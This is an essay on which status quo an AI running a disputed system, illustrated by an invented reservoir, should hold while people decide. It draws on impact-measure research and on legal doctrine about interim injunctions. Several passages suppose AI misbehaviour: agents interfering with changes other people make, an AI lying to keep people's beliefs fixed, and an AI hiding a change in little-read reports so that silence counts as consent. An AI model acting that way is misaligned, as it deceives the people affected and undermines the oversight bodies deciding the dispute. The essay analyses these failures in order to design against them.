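# Which status quo should an AI hold to while a collective decision is pending?

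## What does it mean for an AI to keep the status quo while people decide?

In AI safety research, a baseline is the state of the world, or the course of events, against which researchers measure an AI's effects. The idea comes from work on side effects. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) give the example of an agent that should carry a box across a room without breaking vases. To say that the agent broke a vase, we have to compare the result with a world in which the vase is still whole, and that world is the baseline. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call it the "default world" and warn that the main intuitive ways of defining it have shortcomings.

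The choice of baseline becomes political once an AI is running something that people disagree about. Suppose that some of the people affected object to what the AI has been doing, and that a council, a court or an electorate has to settle the dispute. The AI keeps working until the decision takes effect. It cannot stand aside in the meantime, because whatever setting it leaves in place has results, and those results become part of the situation that the body is deciding about. The obvious instruction, to keep the status quo until people have decided, can mean several things because conditions change during the wait.

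### A reservoir in week 20

In an invented example, an AI runs a reservoir that holds 100 units of water in week 0. Each week 2 units flow in and 3 flow out through a gate that the AI controls. In week 10 the AI raises the outflow to 4, and nobody objects. In week 16 it raises the outflow to 5. In week 20 the water users object to the second increase, and a council will decide on it in week 30.

| Weeks | Inflow per week | Outflow per week | Change per week | Level at the end |
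|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 90 |
| 10 to 16 | 2 | 4 | −2 | 78 |
| 16 to 20 | 2 | 5 | −3 | 66 |

If someone tells the AI in week 20 to keep the status quo, the instruction could mean three different things. It could mean leaving the gate at 5, its current setting. A user who objected to the second increase will say that the status quo is an outflow of 4 and that the AI departed from it. Someone who cares about the water level rather than the gate could ask the AI to hold the level at 66, which would require cutting the outflow to 2, less than it has ever let out. Each can say in good faith that they are asking for no change, but the amount of water the council finds in week 30 will depend on which of them the AI obeys.

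Telling the AI to do nothing doesn't solve the problem either. By default, doing nothing here means leaving the gate where it is, so the reservoir keeps emptying at the disputed rate. Inaction is a safe fallback for many AI systems. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives this as one reason why Claude should comply when the company itself asks it to pause, writing that such a "null action" is "rarely going to be harmful". That seems right for a system that drafts text, but the reservoir is an exception. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes another, an AI driving a car on a highway, which will probably crash if it does nothing.

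### Four sources of change

An order to change nothing also leaves unclear whose changes it covers. The water level can change for four reasons. Rain and evaporation change it naturally. Other people can change it, for example by diverting a stream above the dam. The AI's earlier actions keep changing it long afterward. The reservoir lost 12 units between the increase in week 16 and the objection in week 20, even though nobody touched the gate in that time. Finally, the AI can change the level through what it does with the gate now.

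By week 20 the reservoir is down 34 units. It would have lost 20 of those with the gate at its original setting of 3. The first increase, which nobody minded, let out one extra unit a week for ten weeks, which accounts for another 10. The second increase, which the users object to, has so far let out one more unit a week for four weeks, which accounts for the remaining 4.

In real cases, the changes an AI causes can rarely be separated cleanly from the changes other people make, because people adjust to what an AI does. If farmers plant thirstier crops because of the higher outflow, their extra demand is a change made by other people and also a result of the AI's earlier action. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) meets this difficulty in its model of a person who takes advice from an AI. Its baseline is how the person acts without the AI, which one could in principle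 observe on the day the AI starts work. But unaided skill decays with disuse, so a year later the same person acting without the AI would no longer match the baseline. The paper keeps its baseline fixed and leaves this drift to future work.

A sound plan can also go wrong because of changes the AI did not make. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026) studies AI agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The screen changes on its own while the agent is still reasoning, so a click that was valid when the agent chose it may be invalid when the agent carries it out. Conditions have much more time to change over ten weeks than during a single step of such an agent's work, so a gate setting chosen for the inflow in week 20 may not suit week 26.

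An instruction that doesn't distinguish between the four sources can do real damage. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) considers an AI trained to have no effect on what humans believe, and concludes that it would lie to people to stop them from changing their minds. People revise their opinions for reasons of their own, and an AI that treats every revision as its own failure has a reason to prevent them all. Preventing changes that the AI did not cause, because they move the world away from the baseline, is called interference. It would be an especially serious fault in an AI waiting for a vote, since voters are supposed to be free to change their minds before they cast it.

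### The penalty formula

Researchers who study impact measures, which quantify how much an AI has changed the world, use a few standard terms. A *state*, written s_t, is a description of the world at step t. In the reservoir example, each step is a week, and the state consists of the water level and the gate setting. An *action*, a_t, is what the AI does at step t, such as raising the outflow by 1. A *policy* is the rule by which the AI picks an action in each state. The next state depends on the current state, the action and often chance. Krakovna and colleagues also assume that one available action is a "no-op", which has the same effect as switching the AI off for that step. The no-op is one way to specify the default action, meaning whatever counts as doing nothing for a given AI.

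The agent receives a reward r for progress on its task. To discourage side effects, researchers subtract a penalty from it, so that at each step the agent gets

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_(t+1); s′_(t+1))

where s′ is the baseline state at the same step, d is the deviation measure, which turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number, and β is a weight. Lindner and colleagues use nearly the same expression, with λ for the weight, and say that it covers most proposals in the literature.

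The penalty has a weight, β, because some side effects are worth having. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent crossing a room can walk around the vase and lose only a little time, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty for breaking the vase is larger than the small gain from walking straight through it, while the penalty for breaking the eggs is smaller than the large reward for the omelette. A flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out breaking either. For the reservoir, the simplest deviation measure is the difference in units between the actual level and the baseline level, which is enough for comparing baselines. The published measures are more elaborate and mostly compare what the agent could still achieve from different states.

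A baseline in this formula is a point to measure from. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) states that side-effects research uses the baseline to measure impact and constrain behaviour, not to judge how well an agent performs. The formula doesn't imply that a reservoir with 100 units is better than one with 66.

Researchers still need a reason to penalise departures from the baseline. Following earlier work, Lindner and colleagues reason that people have generally already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so large changes are a rough proxy for harmful ones. This reason is weak during a dispute, because the council is still deciding whether the present arrangement suits people. An AI that holds to a baseline while it waits therefore needs another justification, presumably that it should not settle by its own conduct what the council is there to decide.

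### Four candidates for the status quo

The *starting-state baseline*, s_0, is the world as it was when the AI went into service.

The *last uncontested state* is the state of affairs just before the dispute that the council now has to decide.

The *inaction counterfactual*, s_t^(0), is the world as it would be at step t had the AI done nothing since it went into service.

The *stepwise-inaction baseline*, s_t^(t-1), is the world as it would be at step t if the AI had done nothing at its latest step but had acted as it did at every earlier step.

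The number in brackets marks the step at which the imagined inaction begins. The last uncontested state has no symbol because it does not come from impact-measure research; it belongs to the law on what parties to a dispute may do before judgment. In week 20, when the actual level is 66, the four candidates give these figures:

| Baseline | Level in week 20 | Distance from 66 | Changes it counts |
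|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, s_0 | 100 | 34 | All changes since week 0, whatever their source |
| Last uncontested state | 78 | 12 | All changes since week 16, whatever their source |
| Inaction counterfactual, s_20^(0) | 80 | 14 | The effects of everything the AI has done |
| Stepwise inaction, s_20^(19) | 66 | 0 | The effects of the AI's latest action |

The figure of 78 assumes that the last uncontested moment came just before the AI raised the outflow to 5. The figure of 80 is what would remain of 100 units after twenty weeks with the gate at 3. The two numbers are close by coincidence. An operator can look up the 78 in the gauge records, but the 80 describes a situation that never happened, so someone has to calculate it from assumptions about the inflow. If the inflow varied with the weather in ways that nobody had recorded, the calculation would give a range instead of a single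 number.

The last row has a zero, even though the reservoir is losing 3 units a week, because the AI left the gate alone at its latest step, so its action was the same as doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), a later paper that adopts the stepwise baseline, cites as an advantage of this baseline that an agent incurs no penalty when it does not act.

So the same facts yield a deviation of 34 units or none, depending on the baseline, and an AI that tries to keep the deviation small will act differently under each one. The starting-state baseline gives it a reason to resist even losses it did not cause. The inaction counterfactual gives it a reason to cancel the results of its own earlier actions, which researchers call offsetting. In this case, that would include canceling the first increase, to which nobody objected. The stepwise baseline allows it to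 leave the gate at 5 for all ten weeks without penalty.

### Work on neighbouring questions

Nobody appears to have published an answer to the question of which baseline an AI should hold to while a collective decision about it is pending. The nearest work on collective decisions is about who makes them. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) describe six levels of power transfer, from a company or other single authority that decides alone to a democratic system that also decides when and how to use democratic processes. They say these processes might suit decisions made by AI systems with a significant role in running "utility-scale infrastructure", which would include a reservoir. They also concede that democratic systems can be very slow. The levels specify how binding the outcome is, but not what the AI should do with the reservoir's gate until the decision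 is made.

Other proposals avoid the waiting period by having people decide before the action. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), the people affected agree on thresholds that a finished system must meet before anyone may deploy it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) has an agent stop before a high-impact step, state exactly what it is about to do and ask for approval. Both help with actions that have not happened yet, but in the reservoir case the users objected four weeks after the disputed action, while its effects were still accumulating.

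Arbitration law has a procedure for the period before a decision. The Model Law on International Commercial Arbitration is a template that states can enact, written by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law. Since 2006, its standard version has included a chapter on interim measures, which are temporary orders that bind a party until the tribunal has ruled. In the wording that the Hong Kong Department of Justice quotes, a tribunal may order a party to "maintain or restore the status quo pending determination of the dispute". The Washington State Legislature's *Power of arbitral tribunal to order interim measures* uses the same words. "Maintain or restore" could cover both leaving the gate at 5 and putting it back to 4, and the clause doesn't specify the date that defines the status quo. This is workable for a tribunal because a party asks for the order and the arbitrators then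 say what it requires. The AI has to set the gate in week 20, before anyone has ruled. An answer for the AI has to combine the exact definitions in impact-measure research with the experience of actual disputes in the law of interim measures.

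## What happens if the AI holds the world in its starting state?

The starting state is the easiest of the four candidates to write down. The baseline is the same state, s_0, at every step, so the penalty becomes β · d(s_(t+1); s_0). An operator applying it to the reservoir in week 20 needs only the gauge reading from the day the AI went into service, which was 100 units. Nobody has to guess what would have happened otherwise, and users who disagree about the outflow can still agree on that reading.

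### Reading preferences from the starting state

The starting state may also deserve protection because it reflects what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that when a robot arrives in a place where people have been living, the place is "already optimized for what humans want". If an intact vase stands in the middle of a room, people have presumably been walking around it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) describes an untrodden carpet beside a paved path, which suggests that people have deliberately kept off the carpet. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards, which nobody would have built without caring about it.

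Shah and colleagues turn this into an algorithm. Suppose one person, Alice, acted in the room for some time before the robot arrived, and the robot sees only the result, s_0. For each guess θ at what Alice cares about, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of all the histories that would have ended in s_0. The sum is p(s_0 | θ), and the algorithm picks the θ that makes it highest. An intact vase is very likely if Alice dislikes broken vases, and less likely if she doesn't mind them, because some of her routes would then have gone through it. The longer the vase has survived, the stronger the evidence that she dislikes broken vases. *Learning What to Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach from small grid worlds to simulated robots.

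This supports treating the starting state as evidence about what people want, which is a weaker claim than that an AI should hold the world in that state. Shah and colleagues compared the two approaches in test rooms, including one with a toy train on a track. An agent penalized for any departure from the starting state immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. Their algorithm gave the train's position no weight, because the position revealed nothing about Alice, but it inferred that she wanted the train unbroken.

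The reservoir's 100 units look more like the position of the train than like the vase. With 2 units flowing in and 3 flowing out, the level was already falling when the AI started, so 100 was only that day's reading. If people had arranged anything, it was probably the outflow of 3. But an AI can work this out only if it knows how the level behaves by itself. Shah and colleagues assume the robot has this knowledge and say that without it, it is hard to tell which features people created. Krakovna and colleagues are more doubtful and expect the method to produce interference in changing environments, because it still uses the starting state as its baseline.

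A dispute weakens the argument further. The algorithm assumes a single Alice, and Shah and colleagues leave the case of several people with different goals to future work. When water users disagree, the arrangement on the day of deployment may show who had got their way by then rather than what they all wanted.

The cruder rule of resisting every departure from s_0 does have the advantage that it would protect the oxygen in the atmosphere. Shah and colleagues admit that the algorithm would not infer that people want the oxygen there, because nobody arranged for it to be there.

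### Keeping a way back

Robot researchers use the starting state for a more practical purpose, to let a robot that learns by trial and error begin again after each attempt. If the robot has knocked its work off the table, someone has to put it back. Many learning methods assume that any state can eventually be reached from any other. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before exploring much, and restricts the robot to exploring in ways that preserve its ability to return.

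In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) train two policies together. A forward policy attempts the task, and a reset policy learns to return the robot and its surroundings to a starting state. Before the robot takes an action the forward policy proposes, the reset policy estimates the value of trying to return afterwards, which in the simplest version is the probability of success. If this value is below a threshold, the robot doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. A person steps in only after repeated failures. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training and needed half as many manual resets. With a simulated running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many.

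In these simulations, the starting state doesn't need to be good, because it is only where the next attempt begins. The robot is also alone in them, whereas a reservoir supplies other people and isn't reset between attempts.

### Why the AI interferes

If we again measure the deviation in units of water, the AI incurs a penalty of β each week for every unit by which the level falls short of 100. The penalty is the same whether the unit evaporates, a farmer diverts it upstream or the AI lets it through the gate. So the AI gains as much from stopping the farmer from diverting a unit as from releasing one unit less itself.

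Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant. A dish travels along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer, who will eat it when it reaches the end. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. But eating the dish is irreversible and moves the world away from the starting state, so a penalty based on that state can give the agent a reason to remove the dish before the customer eats it.

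For the reservoir, the table shows what each gate setting would do during the ten-week wait, starting from 66 units.

| Outflow per week | Water released in ten weeks | Level in week 30 | Distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 36 | 64 |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 30 | 56 | 44 |
| 2 | 20 | 66 | 34 |
| 0 | 0 | 86 | 14 |

The AI comes closest to the baseline by shutting the gate completely, but it still falls 14 units short, because regaining 34 units at 2 a week takes seventeen weeks. The users, who had objected only to the increase from 4 to 5, get no water, and the fields may already have dried out when the council decides in week 30.

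Whether the AI goes that far depends on β and on its reward for supplying water. If the AI holds back a unit in the first week of the wait, that unit is still in the reservoir at each of the ten weekly penalty calculations, so the AI avoids 10β in penalties. It will release the unit only if the reward is greater than 10β. For a wait of n weeks the threshold is nβ, so the longer the council takes, the more reason the AI has to cut people off at the start. Lowering β could keep the water flowing, but it would also weaken the penalty on the AI's own damage.

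Naiff and Goel drop this baseline from their review at an early stage, because they consider such stagnation undesirable in the real world.

### When the starting state is out of reach

A different deviation measure would avoid some of this. Instead of counting units, the AI could measure how hard it is to get back to the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues define this *unreachability* as

d_UR(s_t; s_0) = 1 − R(s_t; s_0)

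where R is the reachability of s_0 from the current state. R is 1 if the AI is already there and 0 if it can never get there. In between, the usual version multiplies by a discount factor for each step that the journey takes. With a factor of 0.99 a week, and looking only at the water level, seventeen weeks give R ≈ 0.84 and a penalty of about 0.16.

Suppose the stream dries up permanently in week 21. The reservoir can't return to 100 whatever the AI does, so R is 0 and the penalty is 1, its maximum, whether the AI saves the remaining water or empties the reservoir. Krakovna and colleagues make the same criticism, noting that once an agent has done one irreversible thing, its penalty is no larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. In their restaurant example, an agent with this measure left the sushi alone, but only because the penalty was stuck at 1 and didn't affect its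 choices. With more sensitive measures, the agent did interfere.

If the description of the starting state covered everything in the world, the AI would be in this position almost from the first day. Crops grow and people get older, and no gate setting reverses that. So anyone who uses this baseline has to choose which features of the starting state count, and the parties to a dispute may well disagree about the choice.

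### The Church of the Holy Sepulchre

People have tried to freeze an arrangement too. Several Christian communities, chiefly the Greek Orthodox, the Armenians and the Roman Catholics, share the Church of the Holy Sepulchre in Jerusalem. In 1852 the Ottoman sultan rejected a Roman Catholic claim to the main shrines and ordered everyone to keep to the existing arrangement, which became known as the Status Quo. The UN Conciliation Commission for Palestine traces its content to a decree of 1757.

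After the First World War, Britain governed Palestine under a mandate that provided for a commission to settle competing rights in the holy places. Cust (1929), who had spent nearly five years as an administrative officer in Jerusalem, reports in *The Status Quo in the Holy Places* that nobody had managed to set up the commission. The government therefore still had to preserve the Status Quo in every respect, and what might have been a temporary arrangement had become permanent.

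*British and Israeli Maintenance of the Status Quo in the Holy Places* (2003) credits the decree of 1852 with ending the bloody rivalry between Greek Orthodox and Roman Catholics for predominance. But Cust describes a fight in 1901 in which Latin and Orthodox monks drew blood over who should clean the lowest step of a staircase.

Repairs caused particular difficulty. According to Cust, permission to repair a roof or floor implied exclusive possession of it. Cohen (2010) explains that under the Islamic law that governed Palestine, building and repair were proofs of ownership, and whoever roofed a building owned it. Mending a leak therefore amounted to claiming ownership, which gave rival communities a reason to prevent the work. Communities also competed to pay for repairs. The Orthodox claimed the dome over their choir as theirs alone, and when the other communities demanded to share the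 cost of repairing it, the Orthodox refused. In the parts of the church that were openly in dispute, no community could repair anything.

The building decayed regardless, and Cust blames the "fetters" of the Status Quo for the dirt and dilapidation in many parts of it. The authorities had to make exceptions. When work in a disputed part became urgent, the government did it and left open who would pay. In 1921 the Orthodox repaired the latch of a courtyard door and the Latins objected. Officials found that the municipality had done similar work in 1879 and 1906, and ruled that the three main communities must pay for such repairs jointly or leave them to the local authorities. In 1927, after a piece of the carving above the entrance disappeared, the government did protective work at the three communities' joint expense.

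An earthquake that year made matters worse, and *Restoration of Church*, a 1936 newspaper report, describes the building as increasingly dangerous ever since. By then the British colonial secretary had told Parliament that the most urgent work was under way, according to *Church of Holy Sepulchre* (1934). The government of Palestine was paying for it provisionally and would discuss permanent repairs with the church authorities. The repairs revived the old quarrel, and in 1938 The Times reported that the Copts, a smaller community in the church, were seeking Egypt's help to claim a share in the work. The three main communities insisted that they alone owned the structure and should repair it. Restoration was again in progress in 2024, when Catholic World Report's *What is the ‘Status Quo’ that governs some of Jerusalem’s holiest sites?* noted that the communities had to discuss even how to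 reroute their processions around the works.

The sultan had frozen rights and customs, which people can keep constant by agreement, but no agreement could stop the stone from deteriorating. The exceptions were tolerable because someone without a claim did the work. An operator could take a similar approach to the reservoir by letting the AI release water in an emergency, on the explicit understanding that the release doesn't strengthen either side's case.

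The case also suggests that a starting state may be hard to observe. The government's chief secretary, introducing Cust's account, called the Status Quo "one of the most fluid and imprecise codes in the world". Cust wrote that nobody had previously tried to codify the practice that officials were supposed to preserve. An AI will usually have better records than those officials did, but only of what someone thought to measure on the first day.

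### Where the baseline works

Krakovna and colleagues accept the starting-state baseline when the agent is the only source of change, as in a room where only the robot moves things. The robot then causes every departure from the starting state, and there is nobody for it to interfere with.

Short waits also help, because the AI's reason to withhold water grows with n. If the council could decide within an hour, the AI would gain very little by shutting the gate. But the baseline is set when the AI is deployed, not when someone objects. If the AI has been running for years, the world will already be far from s_0 when even a short wait begins, so the baseline suits recently deployed systems.

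It also suits things that only the AI can change, such as the gate, even when other things around them are changing. The gate stood at 3 in week 0, and an AI told to keep it there, whatever happens to the reservoir's level, could comply immediately. It would have no reason to stop farmers from diverting the stream, and the reservoir would hold 56 units in week 30. But the AI would also cancel the week 10 increase, which nobody had objected to and which some users may have planted their crops for.

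## How can one tell which state was the last uncontested one?

Going back to the last uncontested state would undo only the disputed change and leave the week 10 increase in place. But someone has to date that state, and in the reservoir case the date could be week 16, when the AI made the second increase, or week 20, when the users objected.

Courts have long had to choose between such dates when they order interim measures. American courts call such an order a preliminary injunction and often describe its purpose as preserving the status quo.

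### Acting first

The search engine company GoTo had used its logo since December 1997. In December 1998, Disney put a similar logo online in a trial version of its competing Go Network. GoTo complained that month and sued in February 1999. When a judge ordered Disney to stop using the logo, Disney argued that the order changed the status quo. O'Scannlain (2000), in *Goto.com, Inc. v. the Walt Disney Company*, rejected this argument on behalf of a federal appeals court. He defined the status quo as "the last uncontested status which preceded the pending controversy", a formula he took from a 1963 decision that quoted one from 1958. In this case, it was the situation before Disney first used its logo.

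O'Scannlain added that, on Disney's reading, nobody could ever sue over an infringement that had already begun. His definition stops a party from acting first and then asking the court to protect the result. An AI needs the same restraint even if it isn't trying to outmaneuver anyone, because it can move a gate in seconds, while water users may need weeks to notice and agree on an objection.

The formula's wording doesn't quite produce this outcome. Disney's logo was online for a short time before GoTo complained, and nobody contested it then, so a literal reader could say that the last uncontested status included the logo. O'Scannlain instead went back to the time before the disputed conduct. For the reservoir, that is just before the increase in week 16.

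He dealt with GoTo's delay under a different rule. A trademark owner who knowingly lets someone else use the mark for a long time without objecting can lose the right to complain. The earlier cases he cited involved delays of eight years and two years. GoTo had objected within two weeks.

A Texas court reached a different result because the silence had lasted much longer. On the first day of early voting in 2004, two Democratic candidates sued a Republican political committee, claiming that it had been collecting corporate money illegally for four years. A trial judge banned the practice for fourteen days, until the day after the election. Hecht (2004), writing for the Supreme Court of Texas in In re Newton, used nearly the same formula as O'Scannlain but found that the status quo was the fundraising itself. The committee had to report its activities publicly, and there was no sign that anyone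 had challenged them before. The court told the judge to lift the ban.

The two decisions are compatible if we start from the moment before the disputed change and move the date forward only when people knew about the change and let it stand for a long time. The required length of time would have to be set in advance for each kind of system. Suppose the council had given users eight weeks to object to any new gate setting. The second increase was four weeks old in week 20, so it would still be open to challenge, while the first was ten weeks old and would count as settled. Any limit from four to nine weeks gives the same answer in this case.

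### Four status quos for one law

The last uncontested state is harder to date when several authorities have acted in turn. In 2023 Idaho passed a law against treatments intended to change a child's sex, from puberty blockers to surgery. Two minors and their parents sued, and a few days before the law was due to take effect, a federal judge barred the state from enforcing any of it. An appeals court left that order in place. In Labrador v. Poe (*Official Reports of the Supreme Court*, 2024), the U.S. Supreme Court let Idaho enforce the law except against the treatments that the two minors wanted.

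Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, explained in a separate opinion why the Court couldn't simply preserve the status quo in such cases. The status quo could be the situation before the state enacted the law, after enactment but before any injunction, after the trial judge's ruling, or after the appeals court's ruling. He considered all four defensible and saw no principled reason to pick one as a general rule. Barrett had called the status quo a "tricky metric" in an earlier case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Kavanaugh's Concurrence in Labrador v. Poe*.

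Kavanaugh also thought that any fixed rule would have bad results. If courts always restored the law as it stood before enactment, they would block some plainly constitutional laws for years. If they always kept new laws in force, people would live for years under some plainly unconstitutional ones.

The reservoir case raises a milder form of this problem. Always returning to the setting before the change protects users from the AI's bad decisions, but it also lets them suspend a good one until the council decides. I still think the AI should go back, because unlike the representatives who passed the Idaho law, it was not elected. If the council had approved the increase in week 16, Kavanaugh's objection would apply fully.

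When an interim order would do serious harm whichever way it went, Kavanaugh would estimate who is likely to win in the end. Judges can do this because the final decision also belongs to the courts. An AI that set the gate according to its own forecast of the council's decision would be deciding the matter itself for ten weeks, and its forecast might sway the council. Kavanaugh saw a related danger in the courts, where a written opinion on the likely outcome can have a "lock-in effect" on the judges who hear the case later. Bray (2025), in *The Purpose of the Preliminary Injunction*, objects to the growing weight courts give the merits in these orders, and Brooks (2023) would have courts also consider which options an order keeps open.

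Another response is to drop the status quo from the test. Lannetti (2015), in *The "Test"--Or Lack Thereof--For Issuance of Virginia Temporary Injunctions*, draws on Thomas Lee's 2001 article *Preliminary Injunctions and the Status Quo* to describe a disagreement among courts. Some treat preserving the status quo only as a general description of what an injunction is for, while others demand a stronger case from anyone whose request would alter it. Under the stricter practice, the date used to define the status quo can decide the case, because the party who prefers the arrangement on that date has less to prove.

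Lannetti, a Virginia judge, recommends a test that doesn't depend on the status quo. The applicant would have to show a better than even chance of winning, and a better than even chance of suffering irreparable harm before the trial. That harm would also have to exceed the harm an injunction would do to the other side, and not be outweighed by the public interest. A council could use such a test if it met in week 20 to give the AI interim instructions, but the AI would still need a baseline until then.

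### When the last uncontested state is unlawful or harmful

The candidates in In re Newton argued that a court can't preserve illegal conduct as the status quo. Hecht agreed, but he wouldn't assume that the fundraising was illegal. The trial judge had heard no evidence, and the meaning of the election law was itself in dispute.

Hecht relied partly on a dispute between two Texas cities. Arlington was discharging sludge from its water treatment into its sewers, which carried it to a plant in Fort Worth. Fort Worth said that this had become illegal when an agreement between the cities expired. An appeals court accepted that illegal conduct cannot be the status quo, but whether the discharge was illegal was the central question of the lawsuit. The court therefore preserved the situation that existed just before the agreement allegedly ended, which allowed the discharge to continue.

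An AI could follow the same distinction. If the reservoir's license plainly caps the outflow at 4, the AI shouldn't keep the gate at 5, however long users have tolerated it. If the two sides read the license differently, the AI shouldn't settle the dispute by moving the gate, and should go by the date instead.

A lawful state can still be harmful, as a dispute over a lake shows. In 1968 the builders of a canal across Florida completed a dam on the Ocklawaha River. The lake it created flooded about 13,000 acres, and the trees still standing in the water began to die. President Nixon halted the canal in January 1971, and the Forest Service recommended draining the lake to save as many trees as possible. Supporters of the canal then obtained an injunction that kept the water at eighteen feet above sea level. The trial judge reasoned that the completed lake had become a status quo that would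 normally deserve protection. He allowed a lower level for part of 1972, but in January 1973 he refused to extend it, despite scientists' warnings that up to 120,000 trees could die.

In *Canal Authority of the State of Florida v. Callaway*, Thornberry (1974) sent the case back for reconsideration. "There is always a status quo," he wrote, and he saw no "particular magic" in the phrase. An injunction should prevent irreparable injury so that the court can still make a meaningful decision after the trial. If the existing situation is causing the injury, the court has to change it, which may mean going back to the last uncontested state or letting the parties do something new. The operators could refill the lake if the canal's supporters won, but new trees would take decades to replace the old ones. Thornberry therefore thought the injunction against lowering the lake might have been causing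 the kind of injury it was supposed to prevent. The following year, the appeals court upheld a refusal to forbid the lowering of the lake (ELR, *Canal Auth. of Fla. v. Callaway*, 1975).

It isn't obvious what the last uncontested state of the Ocklawaha was. It was presumably the full lake if the dispute was about the lake's level, but the river before the dam if the dispute was about the canal. The users of the reservoir could create the same ambiguity. If they object to the second increase, the last uncontested outflow was 4, but if they complain that the AI has been releasing too much water all along, it was 3.

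Thornberry's reasoning also supports an exception for irreversible harm. Suppose a farmer planted an orchard after week 16 that will die if the outflow drops back to 4. Leaving the gate at 5 for ten weeks would release ten extra units of water, which the AI could recover by later running the gate one unit lower for ten weeks. The orchard would take years to regrow, which is a good reason to leave the gate at 5 despite the date. But if the AI could invoke this exception on its own estimate, it might find a reason to keep any setting it liked. Thornberry insisted that whoever wants an injunction must prove the harm. An operator could similarly require the farmer to show that the orchard is at risk and someone other than the AI to confirm it.

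### The critical date

Two countries that claim the same island can each print maps and send officials there after learning that the other objects. International courts therefore look for a *critical date*, the date on which the dispute took definite shape. *Passing of Sovereignty* (Tanaka, 2008) quotes the jurist Gerald Fitzmaurice, who described it as the date after which the parties' actions "can no longer affect the issue". Judges can then disregard later acts that a state probably carried out only to strengthen its claim.

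The International Court of Justice (2002) decided such a dispute between Indonesia and Malaysia over Ligitan and Sipadan, two tiny islands off Borneo. Indonesia argued that a 1979 Malaysian map was irrelevant because the dispute had crystallized in 1969. The court held that acts after this "critical date" count only if they are a normal continuation of earlier ones. Malaysia won because it and its predecessors had long administered the islands. The court's overview of the case, *Sovereignty over Pulau Ligitan and Pulau Sipadan (Indonesia/Malaysia)*, notes that neither Indonesia nor the Netherlands, its former colonial ruler, protested at the time.

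The allowance for normal continuation would be useful for an AI, which can't stop operating while it waits. If it has always opened the gate a little further after heavy rain, it can keep doing so in week 23, and nobody should treat this as a move in the dispute. Raising the outflow to 6 for the first time would be such a move, and if farmers then came to depend on the extra water, the council should not count that dependence in the AI's favor.

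Six years later the court had to date a dispute between Malaysia and Singapore over the island of Pedra Branca. Malaysia had published a map on 21 December 1979 that put the island in its waters, and Singapore protested on 14 February 1980. Tanaka reports that the court used the day of the protest as the critical date. For two smaller features nearby, it chose 6 February 1993, because the question of who owned them first came up in negotiations that month. A dispute can have several critical dates, so an AI doesn't need a single date for everything that happens at the reservoir.

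O'Scannlain used the date of the disputed conduct and the international court used the date of the protest, probably because they needed the date for different purposes. O'Scannlain had to decide what Disney should go back to. The international court had to decide which acts counted as evidence, and a map by itself changed nothing on the island.

### Week 16 or week 20

Week 16 is therefore the better guide to where the AI should set the gate, and week 20 is the better guide to which of its later actions the council should ignore. If the AI used week 20 for both, it would leave the gate at 5 and keep the benefit of having acted first. Using week 16 for the gate would return the outflow to 4, and the reservoir would hold ten more units by the time the council decides. That still wouldn't recover the four extra units the AI released before anyone objected, and it remains open whether the AI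 should restore the week 16 water level or only the gate setting.

Going back can also be gradual. After GoTo won its injunction, it proposed an amendment that let Disney phase out many uses of the logo. The AI could likewise lower the outflow in small steps over a week or two, which would release a little more water than an immediate cut but give users time to adjust.

### Who can contest, and how

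A court hears people with a recognized stake in the case. In the Florida dispute, these included environmental groups, local authorities and supporters of the canal. An AI may affect many people whom no procedure recognizes, such as villagers downstream who have no water contract. If only contract holders could contest a gate setting, the AI might treat a change as uncontested even though half the valley opposed it.

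If any complaint were enough to restore the earlier state, one person could cancel every recent change. The law avoids this by giving a complaint little immediate effect. Disney kept its logo online for almost eleven months after GoTo complained, until a judge ordered it to stop using the logo. The appeals court then suspended that order for another two months while it considered the case.

People can also time a complaint for maximum effect. Hecht found nothing in the candidates' pleadings to explain why they had waited until voting began. The trial judge had scheduled the next hearing for the day after the election, so the temporary ban would in practice have decided the matter for that election. A water user could likewise wait until planting week to object.

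It would help to separate recording an objection from acting on it. Anyone affected could file an objection, and the council would disregard any new moves the AI made from that date. The AI would return the gate to its earlier setting only once the council, or an official acting for it, had accepted the matter for decision. If that took two weeks, the reservoir would lose two more units than if the AI had responded at once. That loss seems tolerable to keep a single user from controlling the gate, but it would be too large if acceptance took months.

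### When people learn of changes from the AI

Silence is evidence of consent only if people knew what was happening. O'Scannlain's rule about delay applies to owners who *knowingly* let an infringement continue, and Hecht stressed that the political committee had to report its activities publicly. The reservoir's users may have no source of information except the AI's own reports.

This could reward late reporting. Suppose users learn of the second increase from a report in week 26 and object at once. By then the AI has released ten extra units instead of four. If the last uncontested state were the one just before the objection, the AI could also keep the gate at 5 from then on. An AI rewarded for supplying water would have a reason to put the change in a report that few people read.

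Dating the state from the change itself removes most of this advantage, because the AI must then return to 4 however late the users find out. The time limit for objections should start only when users receive clear notice. An entry in a log of several thousand gate readings wouldn't count as clear notice. The operator should also have a gauge that the AI doesn't control, because otherwise the AI's records would be the only evidence of when the change happened. And if the AI persuades users that nothing important has changed, their silence is weak evidence that they accept the new setting.

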